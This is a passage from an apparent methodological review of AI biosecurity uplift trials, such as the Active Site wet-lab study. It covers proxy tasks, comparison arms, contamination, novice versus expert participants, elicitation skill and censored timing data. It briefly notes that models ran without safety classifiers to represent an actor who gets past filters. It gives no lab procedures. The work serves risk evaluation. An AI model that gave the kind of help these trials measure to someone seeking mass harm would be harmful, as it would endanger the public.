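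Hand skill does not explain the rest very well, although Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstration conveys some skills better than text. Among their tasks, cell culture, which depends heavily on touch and sight, showed the clearest sign of a benefit from AI. Molecular cloning begins with a computer-based puzzle of the kind AI is supposed to excel at, yet people in the AI arm were no more likely to finish cloning, although they got further through the intermediate steps. Bad advice was part of the reason. Of the 60 people in the AI arm who requested materials for cloning, only 29 used a workable approach in their last attempt, according to Rodriguez and colleagues. A harder benchmark question about the same puzzle might have predicted the cloning result better than a general test of biology knowledge did.

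The two studies cannot both forecast AI's effect on the whole target task well, though each could reasonably forecast a different part of it. For any task that ends in hands-on laboratory work, the wet-lab trial is stronger evidence because it required people to carry out the work. Zhang and colleagues seem to go too far in suggesting that AI may be lowering the barrier of tacit knowledge, since all their tasks were digital. In the same discussion, they call the effect in physical laboratories an urgent open question.

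Even if the two proxies had agreed, both could have been misleading about the target task, because both left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

### How small effects and missing steps combine

The effect of leaving a step out of the proxy task depends on how the steps combine. Suppose a task has ten steps, a person must pass each one to reach the next, and AI raises the success rate at every step by a factor of 1.1. AI then raises the success rate for the whole task by a factor of 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. If the success rate at each step is 70% in the internet arm and 77% in the AI arm, 2.8% of the internet arm and 7.3% of the AI arm finish all ten. A study of any one step would need about 600 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A series of smaller studies could therefore find no significant difference at any step even though AI more than doubled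 the number of people who finished the whole task.

The task might also have an eleventh step that no study has tested. If nobody can pass it, even with AI, the success rate for the whole task is zero in both arms, whatever the benefit at the other ten steps. If one person in ten can pass it in each arm, the ratio stays at 2.6, but the success rates fall to 0.28% and 0.73%. If only people with AI can pass it, the studies have missed the most important effect. Researchers can't tell which of these is true by combining results from the steps they tested.

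The figure of 2.6 also depends on assumptions that may not hold.

**Risk ratios for successive steps can be multiplied only if each is calculated among people who passed all the earlier steps.** The risk ratios for the three core tasks in the Active Site trial are 1.25, 0.85 and 1.54. Their product is 1.62, but the observed ratio for completing all three was 0.79. Multiplying them counts the benefit at cell culture twice, because only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production. It also ignores the uneven spread of success at cloning. Among those who produced the virus, 5 of 9 in the internet arm had also succeeded at cloning, compared with 4 of 14 in the AI arm. The correct calculation multiplies 1.25 for cell culture by 1.23 for virus production among those who passed cell culture, and then by 0.51 for cloning among those who passed both, which gives the observed 0.79.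 The last ratio rests on nine successes, so it is far too uncertain to use in a prediction, but it shows how much the overall result can depend on which people reach the last step.

The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step, whereas the Active Site trial set no limit. If half of all attempts succeed without AI and 55% succeed with it, the ratio for a single attempt is again 1.1. But after five independent attempts, 96.9% of people without AI and 98.2% of people with it would have passed the step. Over ten such steps, the ratio for the whole task would be about 1.14 instead of 2.6, and AI would mainly save time and materials.

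**Every step needs room for improvement.** If 95% of people already pass a step without AI, the ratio of the pass rate with AI to the pass rate without it cannot exceed about 1.05, and ten such steps multiplied together can give at most 1.67. Uncertainty about each step also compounds. If a researcher knows only that the ratio at each of ten steps lies between 1.0 and 1.2, the ratio for the whole task could be anything from 1 to 6.2.

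Small effects shouldn't be dismissed, because they can compound over several tasks, but multiplying them is a poor way to estimate a large effect. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate for a typical task is 1.42, which compounds to a ratio of 2.9 over three tasks, but the same statistical model gives an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence. To measure compounding directly, a study has to let participants carry their own work from one stage to the next and count how many reach the end.

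### Which skills the task has to represent

A harmless task with a perfect chain of steps would still predict the wrong thing if it tested the wrong skills, and specialists disagree about which skills matter. Writing for SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026) that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for several abilities that take very different amounts of time to learn.

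| Ability | Estimated time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document describes | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgment is a real barrier, but argue that causing harm may not require it. If foundational skills are enough, a lack of laboratory experience gives little protection, because those skills are well documented, quick to learn and fairly tolerant of mistakes. They cite the about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science that American universities awarded in 2022, and the 7,500 students a year who take part in iGEM, a competition in engineering biological systems.

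These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and a working laboratory. Olvera takes the opposite view in *Tacit Knowledge*, arguing that such skills come from hands-on mentorship. The Active Site trial partly supports both views. More than half of the internet arm succeeded at cell culture without a mentor, which is consistent with Jia and colleagues' estimate that manual techniques take weeks to learn. Yet only five of 76 completed the three core tasks, which suggests that completing a whole procedure takes most people much longer than learning its techniques.

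Vogel (2013), in *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, objects to treating the problem as a list of individual techniques. She thinks intelligence analysts pay too much attention to things that are easy to count, such as published information, materials and equipment, and too little to teamwork and the local conditions that equipment needs to work. She describes a published experiment that others failed to repeat, even with free access to the materials and written instructions, because they lacked the original team's sense of when a preparation was ready.

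Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also emphasises groups and places in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She distinguishes an individual's know-how from a team's, which no member fully possesses and which tends to disappear when the team breaks up. An organisation's working habits can also help or hinder people in passing on what they know. Written instructions, including correct ones from an AI, have to be adapted to local equipment, supplies and expertise. A programme has to connect many stages, each with its own specialists, so a failure at one stage can ruin the work of the others. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she argues that the same obstacles constrain small groups, and that secrecy worsens these obstacles by restricting who can talk to whom.

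These accounts come largely from historical cases, and newer tools may have removed some of the difficulties. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) praise the evidence in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book in their reviews for *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, but Eden asks in the introduction whether the book's argument will still hold for new gene-editing methods. Past state programmes may also be a poor guide to what one person with much smaller aims could do.

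That difference in aims seems to be the main source of the disagreement. Jia and colleagues consider the least demanding way to cause harm, while Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes about the full development of a weapon. They are closer on the skills themselves than the titles of their articles suggest. Both treat adaptation to local conditions as slow to learn, and they differ mainly on whether an actor could do without it. No wet-lab study can settle whether an actor could, because the answer depends on the threat model.

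The answer affects how to interpret a result like Active Site's. If foundational skills are enough, individual bench tasks are fairly representative, but a low risk ratio isn't reassuring, because novices may be able to learn the necessary skills from videos with or without AI. The success rate in the internet arm then matters at least as much as the ratio. If teams and local adaptation are the real obstacle, a trial of people working alone in one well-equipped laboratory tests only a small part of the problem. Their success there would overstate what they could achieve elsewhere, and the trial would not show whether AI helps a team share knowledge.

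Harmless tasks could test some of these missing factors. Participants who succeed in one laboratory could repeat the work in another with different equipment, or a team could hand half-finished work to people who had not seen the earlier stages. If AI's effect stayed about the same after the move or handover, results from individuals in a single laboratory would be easier to generalise. If it changed sharply, a single-laboratory ratio would be a poor forecast even for harmless work. However, researchers could not safely reproduce a covert group's need for secrecy or the years an organisation spends building up know-how.

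## Choosing the participants and the comparison group

Even with a well-chosen task, a study can find a large or small uplift from the same AI, depending on which tools the comparison group may use. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring harmful uplift against "conventional tools", but what counts as conventional changes over time. In 2020 search engines returned a list of links, but now they often put an AI-written answer above the list.

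### Compared with what?

Suppose, with invented figures, that 24% of novices succeed at a proxy task when they have a chatbot and the internet.

| What the comparison group may use | Success without the chatbot | Success with it | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet with no AI at all | 12% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Internet as it now is, with AI in the search results | 16% | 24% | 1.5 |
| Internet plus human advice, with the same advice in the AI arm | 20% | 28% | 1.4 |
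| Internet plus human advice, with no advice in the AI arm | 20% | 24% | 1.2 |

All four ratios are correct, but they measure different things. A comparison with an AI-free internet measures how much AI as a technology has added to what novices can do. A comparison with today's internet measures how much a chatbot adds for someone who already gets AI answers from a search engine, which is closer to the definition of uplift as a gain over the resources people would have anyway. Including human advice makes sense if the threat model includes a friend or colleague who knows the work. Giving it to both groups measures what AI adds to the advice, while giving it only to the comparison group tests whether AI can replace an adviser.

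Human advice is the hardest of these to standardise because advisers differ in skill and patience. An adviser who knows which arm a participant is in may also help some people more than others. In the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues let specialists help anyone who was stuck, so the comparison was closer to the third row of the table than to the first.

Paskov and colleagues found the same variety in practice. They approached 53 people who had run or were running uplift studies, and 16 agreed to be interviewed in July and August 2025. The 16 studies discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, and six were about biology. Some gave the comparison group only basic internet search, while others gave it human experts or other software. One interviewee pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so even a comparison group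 "without AI" has some technology that earlier workers lacked. The sample leans heavily towards American researchers and includes only one person from an AI company. The study is also not independent of the Active Site trial, because Shen Zhou Hong co-wrote both papers.

The right comparison also changes with time. If researchers test each new model against the tools people already have, every step may look harmless. Five successive models that each raise the success rate by a factor of 1.2 would together raise it about 2.5-fold (1.2⁵), but a study of ordinary size would probably miss each increase. An interviewee called this the "boiling frog" problem. An AI-free comparison group avoids it, but that group becomes less and less like people outside the study. Paskov and colleagues report support for standard comparison conditions that many studies could share. A large study could also include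 both an AI-free group and a group with the ordinary internet of the day, though each group would then be smaller.

### The Active Site rules

Hong and colleagues gave participants laptops and smartphones, and blocked every AI tool they knew of for the internet arm, including the AI summaries in search results. Both arms could use search engines, scientific databases, online textbooks and YouTube. The table shows how each rule might have changed the measured benefit of AI, compared with a study that let people behave as they would at home.

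| Rule | Likely effect on the measured benefit of AI |
|---|---|
| No chatbots or AI search summaries in the internet arm | Larger, because the internet arm loses help that most people now have |
| Forums and social media read-only in both arms, with no messaging, chat rooms or email | Probably larger, because only the AI arm can ask a question and get a reply |
| No study at home in either arm | Unclear |
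| Four hours of training in AI use for everyone before randomization | Larger than among untrained users |
| Staff assess samples without knowing the arm | No particular direction, but less room for bias |

The ban on asking people for help matters most for realism. Under the ban, only novices with a chatbot had a substitute for a teacher, which could exaggerate AI's benefit. But the ban could also have hidden part of that benefit, because AI might help people ask better questions on forums. Some critics of the trial would let both arms use every other tool a real actor might use, and give AI to only one arm. This would be more realistic, but the people who answer forum questions may use chatbots themselves, so the internet arm could get AI help indirectly.

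Study at home could also have favoured either arm. Extra reading time would probably have helped the internet arm more, since its participants had to find and combine information that a chatbot can summarise in a minute. But they could also easily have used an AI model on their own computers. Banning home study protected the comparison, although it left both arms with less time than a determined person would spend.

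Everyone took the AI course before randomization, so the training itself can't explain a difference between the arms. The course's content and the participants' skill in using AI matter more for how much the models helped the AI arm.

Together, the rules more likely exaggerated AI's benefit than hid it, so they are a poor explanation for the lack of a significant effect. But they also cut off human help, which probably lowered success rates in both arms. With so few people completing the core tasks, this would have made any benefit harder to detect.

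### Who knows which arm a participant is in

Participants in an uplift study know which group they are in. Researchers running a drug trial can give the comparison group an identical-looking pill that contains no drug, but they can't give a novice a fake chatbot that stays convincing for eight weeks without being useful. They can still keep the people who judge the results from knowing which group each participant was in.

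In the Active Site trial, an independent statistician assigned participants to the two arms, and participants submitted samples under coded identifiers. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected the samples but had no part in assessing them or analysing the data. They mixed samples from both arms before testing so that the order of arrival would not reveal which arm a sample came from. Most pass marks depended on instrument readings, which left little room for favouritism. Blinding matters more when assessors rate written plans or watch someone's technique.

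It does not control for the participants' own expectations. Those in the AI arm may persist because they think the chatbot will eventually solve the problem, or they may stop thinking for themselves. Those in the internet arm may feel disadvantaged and try less hard, or try harder to prove a point. Hong and colleagues asked participants about this in weeks 2 and 8. Between those weeks, people in the internet arm became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people in the AI arm became less convinced that it had. Ratings of effort and frustration stayed similar in the two arms, which is some evidence against a large loss of morale in either.

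Paskov and colleagues note that researchers can treat such expectations as a distortion or as part of how people really use AI. In an uplift study, the right choice seems to differ between the arms. A real actor who uses a chatbot also knows it and may expect too much of it, so the effect of those expectations belongs in the result. But a person who works without AI outside a study has not been randomly denied it, so any disappointment participants feel at being assigned to the internet arm is a distortion.

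### When the internet arm uses AI

Researchers call it contamination when people in the comparison group get the treatment, in this case by using a chatbot at home. One interviewee noted that drug trials rarely have this problem, because patients in the comparison group usually can't get the drug.

How much contamination matters depends on how many people use AI. If AI multiplies the success rate by R, and a share c of the internet arm gets the full benefit of AI, the study will on average measure

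R / (1 + c(R − 1))

Suppose that AI doubles the success rate from 10% to 20%, and that the internet arm has 76 people, as in the Active Site trial.

| People in the internet arm who use AI | Success rate in the internet arm | Measured risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 2.00 |
| 4 of 76 | 10.5% | 1.90 |
| 11 of 76 | 11.4% | 1.75 |
| 38 of 76 | 15.0% | 1.33 |
| All 76 | 20.0% | 1.00 |

Four participants in the Active Site trial admitted to using AI against the rules. Two had used it once and two occasionally, so they probably got much less than the full benefit. Another seven didn't answer, and if all seven had used AI throughout, the total would be 11. Contamination would have to be far more common than the survey suggests to hide a doubling. However, the survey relied on people admitting they had broken a rule they were being paid to follow.

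If some people in the comparison group break the rules and use AI, the measured benefit can shrink to nothing, but it can't become a disadvantage unless the rule-breakers gain more from AI than the AI arm does. That is possible in principle, because someone who used a chatbot at home would also have had more time than a person in the AI arm who kept to the study hours. Without that larger gain, rule-breaking can't explain why the Active Site ratio for the core tasks was below 1, at 0.79, though chance easily can.

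Heavy contamination also means a study needs more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%, a study needs about 200 people in each arm. If half the internet arm uses AI, the comparison is between 15% and 20%, and the study needs about 900 people in each arm.

Researchers might try to calculate the true ratio from the measured one, but this magnifies small errors. With half the internet arm using AI, a measured ratio of 1.2 implies a true ratio of 1.5, while a measured ratio of 1.5 implies a true ratio of 3. The interviewees also mention excluding participants who broke the rules. But these participants may be unusually determined or unusually stuck, and removing them from only one arm undoes some of the balance that randomization created. Excluding them works better as a check on the main result, which is how Hong and colleagues used it.

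Preventing AI use is more reliable. Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops, blocking sites on the network, monitoring use, and offering an amnesty at the end of the study so that people can admit to using AI without losing pay. The Active Site trial used the first three. No block can make an internet arm in 2026 completely free of AI because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, people also encounter AI-generated text on ordinary web pages.

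People in the AI arm can also pass on what they have learned, for example by telling a friend in the internet arm which method worked. This spillover lowers the measured ratio in the same way as contamination, but a survey about AI use won't detect it, because the friend hasn't used a chatbot. Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate rooms, but many of their participants were undergraduates from the same city and may well have talked outside the laboratory. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of randomization to the way information spreads. If classmates talk, researchers can assign whole classes to an arm instead of individual students. They then need more participants, because classmates tend to resemble one another and each additional one adds less information.

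Paskov and colleagues describe a trade-off between realism and control. A study that lasts for months in an ordinary setting is more like real AI use, but it gives participants more chances to break the rules or share advice. A supervised afternoon session prevents most of this but is too short for most laboratory work. An expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) called existing trials of human-AI interaction badly designed and uncontrolled. That seems unfair to the Active Site trial, which kept known contamination low over eight weeks. The trial is weaker on how closely its participants resemble the people biosecurity researchers worry about.

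### Paid students as stand-ins

No study can recruit people who intend to cause harm, so the participants, like the tasks, are proxies. In the Active Site trial, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological sciences, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and 18% from the humanities or other fields. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques, but many participants probably knew the vocabulary, which helps in reading a protocol and questioning a chatbot.

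The participants also did well on a test of nonverbal reasoning, averaging about 115 on a scale where the population average is 100. People who scored one standard deviation higher had about 1.9 times the odds of succeeding at cell culture (95% confidence interval 1.24 to 2.94). Prior biology experience made no visible difference, but the entry rules had excluded everyone with much of it. A rough extrapolation from the reasoning scores suggests that the 55% success rate at cell culture in the internet arm might have been nearer 40% among people of average ability. The trial therefore probably overstates what a random member of the public could do. It is unclear whether it also overstates AI's effect. Hong and colleagues found no sign that AI helped one kind of participant more than another, but the trial was too small to detect any but large differences.

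Motivation probably biases the success rates in the other direction. Participants received hourly pay and a bonus for completing the protocol, and on average they attended 37 of the 39 sessions, but regular attendance doesn't show that they were as driven to succeed as a determined actor would be. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, good incentives may dramatically affect how well participants do. A large prize for success would better imitate a determined actor's motivation, but Paskov and colleagues note that it would also give the internet arm a stronger reason to cheat.

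An average can hide a large effect on the participants who most resemble a determined actor. Suppose one participant in ten is exceptionally persistent, and AI raises these people's success rate from 20% to 60% but does nothing for the rest, who succeed 5% of the time. The overall success rate would be 6.5% without AI and 10.5% with it. In a trial the size of Active Site's, that means about five successes without AI and eight with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Researchers could look for such an effect by measuring persistence before the study, for instance with a tedious preliminary task, and announcing in advance that they will analyse the persistent participants separately. They would need many more participants, because detecting a difference in AI's effect between two halves of a sample takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the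 same size.

Active Site's participants also worked alone, which suits a threat model with a lone actor but not one with a group. If four people each have an independent 10% chance of doing a task, the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. If AI doubles each person's chance to 20%, the group's chance rises to 59%. That is 1.7 times the chance without AI, compared with 2 times for an individual, although the group's gain is larger in percentage points (25 rather than 10). Real groups also divide the work and correct each other's mistakes, and AI might replace a missing specialist or only repeat what a member already knows. To measure AI's effect on groups, researchers would have to randomize teams. The 153 participants would have made 51 teams of three, or about 25 in each arm, so a study with the same statistical power would be far more expensive.

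### Are novices the right people to study?

Some critics of the Active Site trial argue that novices were the wrong group to study. They expect better models to give experts useful help long before novices can finish the work with AI, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. In their view, a company that waits for novices to succeed before it restricts a model would be acting too late. They also point out that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and that the main suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States was a senior biodefence researcher.

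The usual reply is that there are far more novices. How much this matters depends on each group's success rate as well as its size. The following figures are invented for a country of 300 million people, and assume that one person in a million in every group wants to cause mass harm.

| Group | People with harmful intent | Success without AI | Success with AI | Risk ratio | Expected extra successes |
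|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public (300 million) | 300 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | 0.30 |
| Biology graduates (2.5 million) | 2.5 | 5% | 10% | 2 | 0.13 |
| Biology doctorates (200,000) | 0.2 | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 0.04 |

Here novices account for most of the additional danger. If their success rates were ten times lower, at 0.01% and 0.02%, the risk ratio would still be 2, but they would account for only 0.03 extra successes, fewer than either of the other groups. A risk ratio alone is not enough to decide which group to worry about, and the lower the novices' success rate, the more the trained groups matter by comparison. Nobody knows the true rates for the target task.

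The claim that experts benefit first is plausible but not well established. OpenAI's 2024 study of written answers included 50 experts and 50 students, and Gupta and colleagues describe its result as at most a mild uplift that was not statistically significant. Paskov and colleagues cite a 2025 trial with experienced software developers as a case where AI did not improve performance. Experts have less to learn from a chatbot and are already good at their usual methods, so it may help them less even if they use it better.

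Experts are harder to test than novices because experts differ so much from one another. A researcher three years past a doctorate and a professor with twenty years in virology are both experts, and an uneven split of such people in a small trial could hide the effect of AI. Critics of the novice trials therefore propose a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with the internet alone and a similar task with AI, and half of them start with AI. Researchers compare each expert's two results, so differences in talent between experts largely cancel out.

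If people's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of r, a crossover study needs about (1 − r)/2 times as many people as a study with two separate arms. With a correlation of 0.7, a crossover study with 15 experts would give as precise an estimate as one with 100 experts split between two arms, which matters when their time is expensive. One of the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed had settled for law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

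These savings depend on the first task affecting the second by the same amount, whether or not people had AI for the first. Suppose that a task takes an expert ten days with the internet alone and six with AI, and that practice makes everyone a day faster the second time. People who start with AI take six days and then nine, while those who start without it take ten and then five. The averages are 5.5 days with AI and 9.5 without it, so alternating the order removes the effect of practice and the estimated benefit of AI is still four days.

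But people who start with AI may also remember what it taught them. If they need only seven days instead of nine for the internet-only task, while the others take ten days and then five as before, the averages are 5.5 days with AI and 8.5 without it, and the estimated saving falls to three days. This effect is called carry-over. Drug researchers deal with it by waiting until the first drug has left the body, but there is no such waiting period for knowledge. Researchers could analyze only the first task, before anyone has changed conditions, but they would then have an ordinary two-arm study with very few people.

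The two tasks also have to be equally difficult, but different enough that doing one doesn't show participants how to do the other. Active Site's success rates in the internet arm ranged from 7% to 78% across its five tasks, so researchers can't assume equal difficulty. They can balance an average difference in difficulty by giving half of each group the tasks in the opposite order, but they can't easily correct for one expert having done a task a hundred times when another has never seen it. Completion time or the number of errors would be a better measure than whether participants pass, because many experts would pass with or without AI.

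A crossover study would probably work best for short, separate problems, such as finding the fault in a failed experiment. For weeks of laboratory work, where people learn as they go, keeping two arms and recruiting people with intermediate experience would be safer. Biology graduates who have finished a practical course but never worked in a laboratory are one example. They are closer to the partly trained actors the critics have in mind, and more of them would probably complete the tasks, which would reduce the floor effect. Researchers could group participants by experience, then randomly assign people within each group to an arm.

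## Setting the AI access and the time allowed

People with some laboratory experience would probably ask a chatbot better questions, so the same model could help them more than it helps a novice. The Active Site co-author writes, in the account published by METR, that such trials measure a model's best performance combined with participants' ability to use it. If participants are bad at elicitation, which means getting a model to give the help it can, a trial can correctly measure how much AI helped them and still understate how much it could help someone else.

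### What the AI arm had

Hong and colleagues gave the AI arm every model from the three companies whose systems did best on biology tests, and blocked all others so that the strength of the treatment would vary less between participants. The models available at the start were Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, and several OpenAI models including o3. Participants could switch between them or use several at once. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to catch dangerous requests. This suits a threat model in which the actor has found a way around the filters, but it may overstate the help available to someone using the public product.

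Participants gained access to two more models during the trial, GPT-5 in session 28 of 39 and Claude Opus 4.1 in session 35. They had GPT-5 for 12 of the 39 sessions (31%), but for 12 of the 17 sessions in which they could work on RNA quantification, which opened in session 23. Comparing AI's effects on early and late tasks therefore partly compares different models. Researchers could avoid this by freezing the list of models on the first day, but participants would then finish the study with models that people outside the study had already replaced.

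The four-hour training course was mostly self-paced exercises. It covered writing prompts, uploading images and documents, and guarding against false answers, using general examples rather than the study's tasks. A course like this can't teach people enough biology to recognize which answers to doubt, though it can make them more suspicious in general. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

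The interface matters too. While developing the Los Alamos pilot, Romero-Severson and colleagues gave volunteers a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, expecting untrained people to prefer it to text. Some volunteers complained that it interrupted them with questions, that its voice was annoying, or that they couldn't get the camera to show their workspace. They mostly went back to reading text. The pilot used a text-only model, and participants reported that its long answers slowed them down. Fixing problems like these might raise the measured uplift without improving the model's knowledge of biology.

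### Does heavier use help?

Participants in the AI arm of the Active Site trial sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about one every ten minutes. Individual use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or roughly a million words. Hong and colleagues report that 40% of the AI arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. The 40% figure excludes Claude because the researchers could not export its files. Claude accounted for about a quarter of all tokens, so the true share of participants who never uploaded an image is probably somewhat lower.

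People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. One standard deviation more tokens per session was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73), and one standard deviation more images with 0.95 times the odds (0.59 to 1.52). Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship between more AI use and more success. This evidence is weak because, starting from the AI arm's overall success rate of 69%, the interval for tokens includes everything from a drop to 61% to a rise to 86%.

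Even a precise estimate would not settle the question, because participants chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling had more reason to ask. Suppose, hypothetically, that heavy use raises everyone's chance of success by ten percentage points, but most heavy users are people who find the work difficult. Heavy users could then succeed less often than light users, even though AI helped them.

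| | Light users who succeed | Heavy users who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 people who find the work easy | 32 of 40 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| 50 people who find it difficult | 5 of 10 (50%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Everyone | 37 of 50 (74%) | 33 of 50 (66%) |

Heavy users do worse overall, even though heavy use helped both kinds of people. The bias could also make heavy use look more helpful than it is, if the most determined participants asked more questions and worked harder at the bench.

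Token count is also a poor measure of how well someone uses a model. A participant who pastes the same error message ten times uses more tokens than one who describes the problem properly once. And if almost nobody in the trial used AI expertly, comparing participants can't show what expert use would achieve. Prior experience with AI dates from before the trial, so it should be less distorted by people turning to AI when they struggled. In the AI arm, participants who reported more experience had slightly lower odds of succeeding at cell culture (odds ratio 0.78, interval 0.46 to 1.31). But the baseline surveys took place in session 5, after laboratory work had begun, so early setbacks may have affected the answers. Participants also rated their own experience, and someone who has used a chatbot for years to write emails may never have asked it to diagnose a failed experiment.

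Education researchers have the same difficulty. *Beyond Access* (2026) describes a summer statistics course in which some students received guidance on using AI for hints and reasoning. The guided students asked for more of that kind of help, and students who used AI this way showed a promising pattern on a later quiz taken without AI. But the researchers did not assign the guidance at random, and they based some comparison groups on what students did after the course began, so they call their findings associations rather than effects.

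Randomly assigning participants to different amounts of training would show its effect more clearly. A study could add a third arm with the same models and much more training, including practice on laboratory problems outside the study's own tasks. Any difference between the two AI arms beyond chance would then be due to the training. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training in future studies, but if the whole AI arm received it, there would be no way to tell how much of the result came from the training.

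### When only some people use AI well

Suppose that AI triples the chance of success for the quarter of participants who use it well and does nothing for the rest. If both groups would be equally successful without AI, the trial will on average show a risk ratio of

(0.25 × 3) + (0.75 × 1) = 1.5

In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the internet arm succeeded on the core sequence. At that rate, a ratio of 1.5 means about eight successes in the AI arm instead of five. A trial of that size would almost certainly fail to detect the difference, and so would also miss the threefold gain among skilled users.

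The dilution depends on the share of successes without AI that would come from the skilled users. If they are also the people most likely to succeed anyway, and would account for half of those successes, the average ratio is 2. If they would account for a tenth, it is 1.2.

The diluted ratio is the right figure for claims about a random novice after four hours of training, but not for claims about an actor who has spent months learning what to ask or who downloads a tool that somebody else has built on top of the model. According to the METR account, such tools can take months to appear, so even a well-run trial of a new model may come too early to include them.

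Novices may have left much of the AI's help unused. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 28%, while the latest models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Those models are newer than the ones the novices used, and the test questions require no bench work, so the gap overstates how much help the novices lost by using AI poorly.

Elicitation skill may matter less as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. If a model can interpret a confused beginner's prompts, the share of people who get the full benefit could rise quickly without better training for users. In the example above, a rise from a quarter to three quarters would increase the ratio from 1.5 to 2.5, even if the best users gained nothing more.

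### How the deadline changes the ratio

The time allowed can change the measured effect just as much. After one attempt in the Los Alamos pilot, three of the five people with AI had finished, compared with one of the five without it, a ratio of 3. After two attempts, the counts were four and three, a ratio of 1.33. With so few participants, the drop could be due to chance, or partly to the specialists' help. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends measuring recovery from failure separately from carrying out the work. In the pilot, that would have meant reporting the second attempt separately and recording how much help each person received before it.

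The ratio should fall over time if AI mainly makes people faster. If AI lets people succeed who otherwise never would, the ratio can stay high however long the study runs. The next table compares the two cases, again with invented figures. In the first, everyone would eventually succeed, and AI doubles the share of remaining participants who succeed each week from 10% to 20%. In the second, AI doubles the share of people who can ever succeed from 30% to 60%, and each week 20% of those who can succeed but haven't yet do so.

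| Time allowed | AI makes people faster: success without and with AI | Ratio | AI makes more people able: success without and with AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 10% and 20% | 2.0 | 6% and 12% | 2.0 |
| 8 weeks | 57% and 83% | 1.5 | 25% and 50% | 2.0 |
| 26 weeks | 94% and nearly 100% | 1.1 | 30% and 60% | 2.0 |

After one week the two cases have the same ratio, but they have very different implications for an actor who has six months. To tell them apart, researchers need to know when people succeeded as well as how many did.

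### Time-to-success curves and censoring

A time-to-success curve shows the share of participants who have passed by each day of a study. Participants who leave before passing, or who are still trying on the last day, make the curve harder to draw because their time to success is known only to be longer than the time they were observed. Statisticians call these participants censored.

The usual method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, includes each person for as long as they remain in the study. Suppose ten people start and two pass in the first week, so 80% have yet to pass. Two others then leave. Three of the remaining six pass in the third week, which halves the share yet to pass from 80% to 40%, so the estimated success rate is 60%. Counting the two who left as failures would give 50%, and excluding them would give 62.5%. The method assumes that people who left would have done as well as those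 who stayed. In a laboratory study, they may well have left because the work was going badly, and the estimate would then be too high.

Averaging the times of only the people who passed can be misleading, though it would be simpler. If some slow participants pass in the final week only because they had AI, their times raise the AI arm's average and make it look as if AI slowed people down.

Hong and colleagues report that the AI arm passed cell culture about six days sooner, based on a difference in restricted means. They averaged the time participants spent without having passed over a 53-day window, counting anyone who never passed for all 53 days. The average was 39.3 days in the internet arm and 33.3 in the AI arm, a difference of 6.0 days (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 11.1). This difference reflects both faster and more frequent success, so it does not mean that a typical successful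 participant saved six days. The gap between the medians, the points at which half of each arm had passed, was larger, at 45 days without AI and 31 with it. Because participants also worked on several tasks at once, Hong and colleagues treat these times as a sign of general efficiency rather than of speed at cell culture alone.

Timing did not clearly differ between the two groups for the later tasks or the core sequence, but these comparisons had little chance of detecting a difference. When nine in ten participants never finish, nearly everyone is counted as taking the whole window, so the two averages are bound to be close. For the core sequence, they were 51.9 and 52.0 days out of 53.

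The medians also show how a deadline can give faster participants a better chance of success, since only people who had passed cell culture could attempt virus production. Half the internet arm had passed cell culture with only eight days of the trial left, while half the AI arm had passed with 22 days left. Part of the AI arm's lead in virus production may therefore have come from having more time for it, and a longer trial might have reduced that lead.

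Estimating how much a longer trial would have changed the cell culture result requires extrapolation. Assuming a constant daily chance of passing, set to match each arm's final success rate, also gives medians very close to the observed ones. If people had kept passing at those rates for six months, about 93% of the internet arm and 98% of the AI arm would have passed, and the ratio would have fallen from 1.25 to 1.05. But many of the people who had not passed by August may never have passed. Only a longer study could show whether the success rates keep rising or level off.

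### How much time would an actor have?

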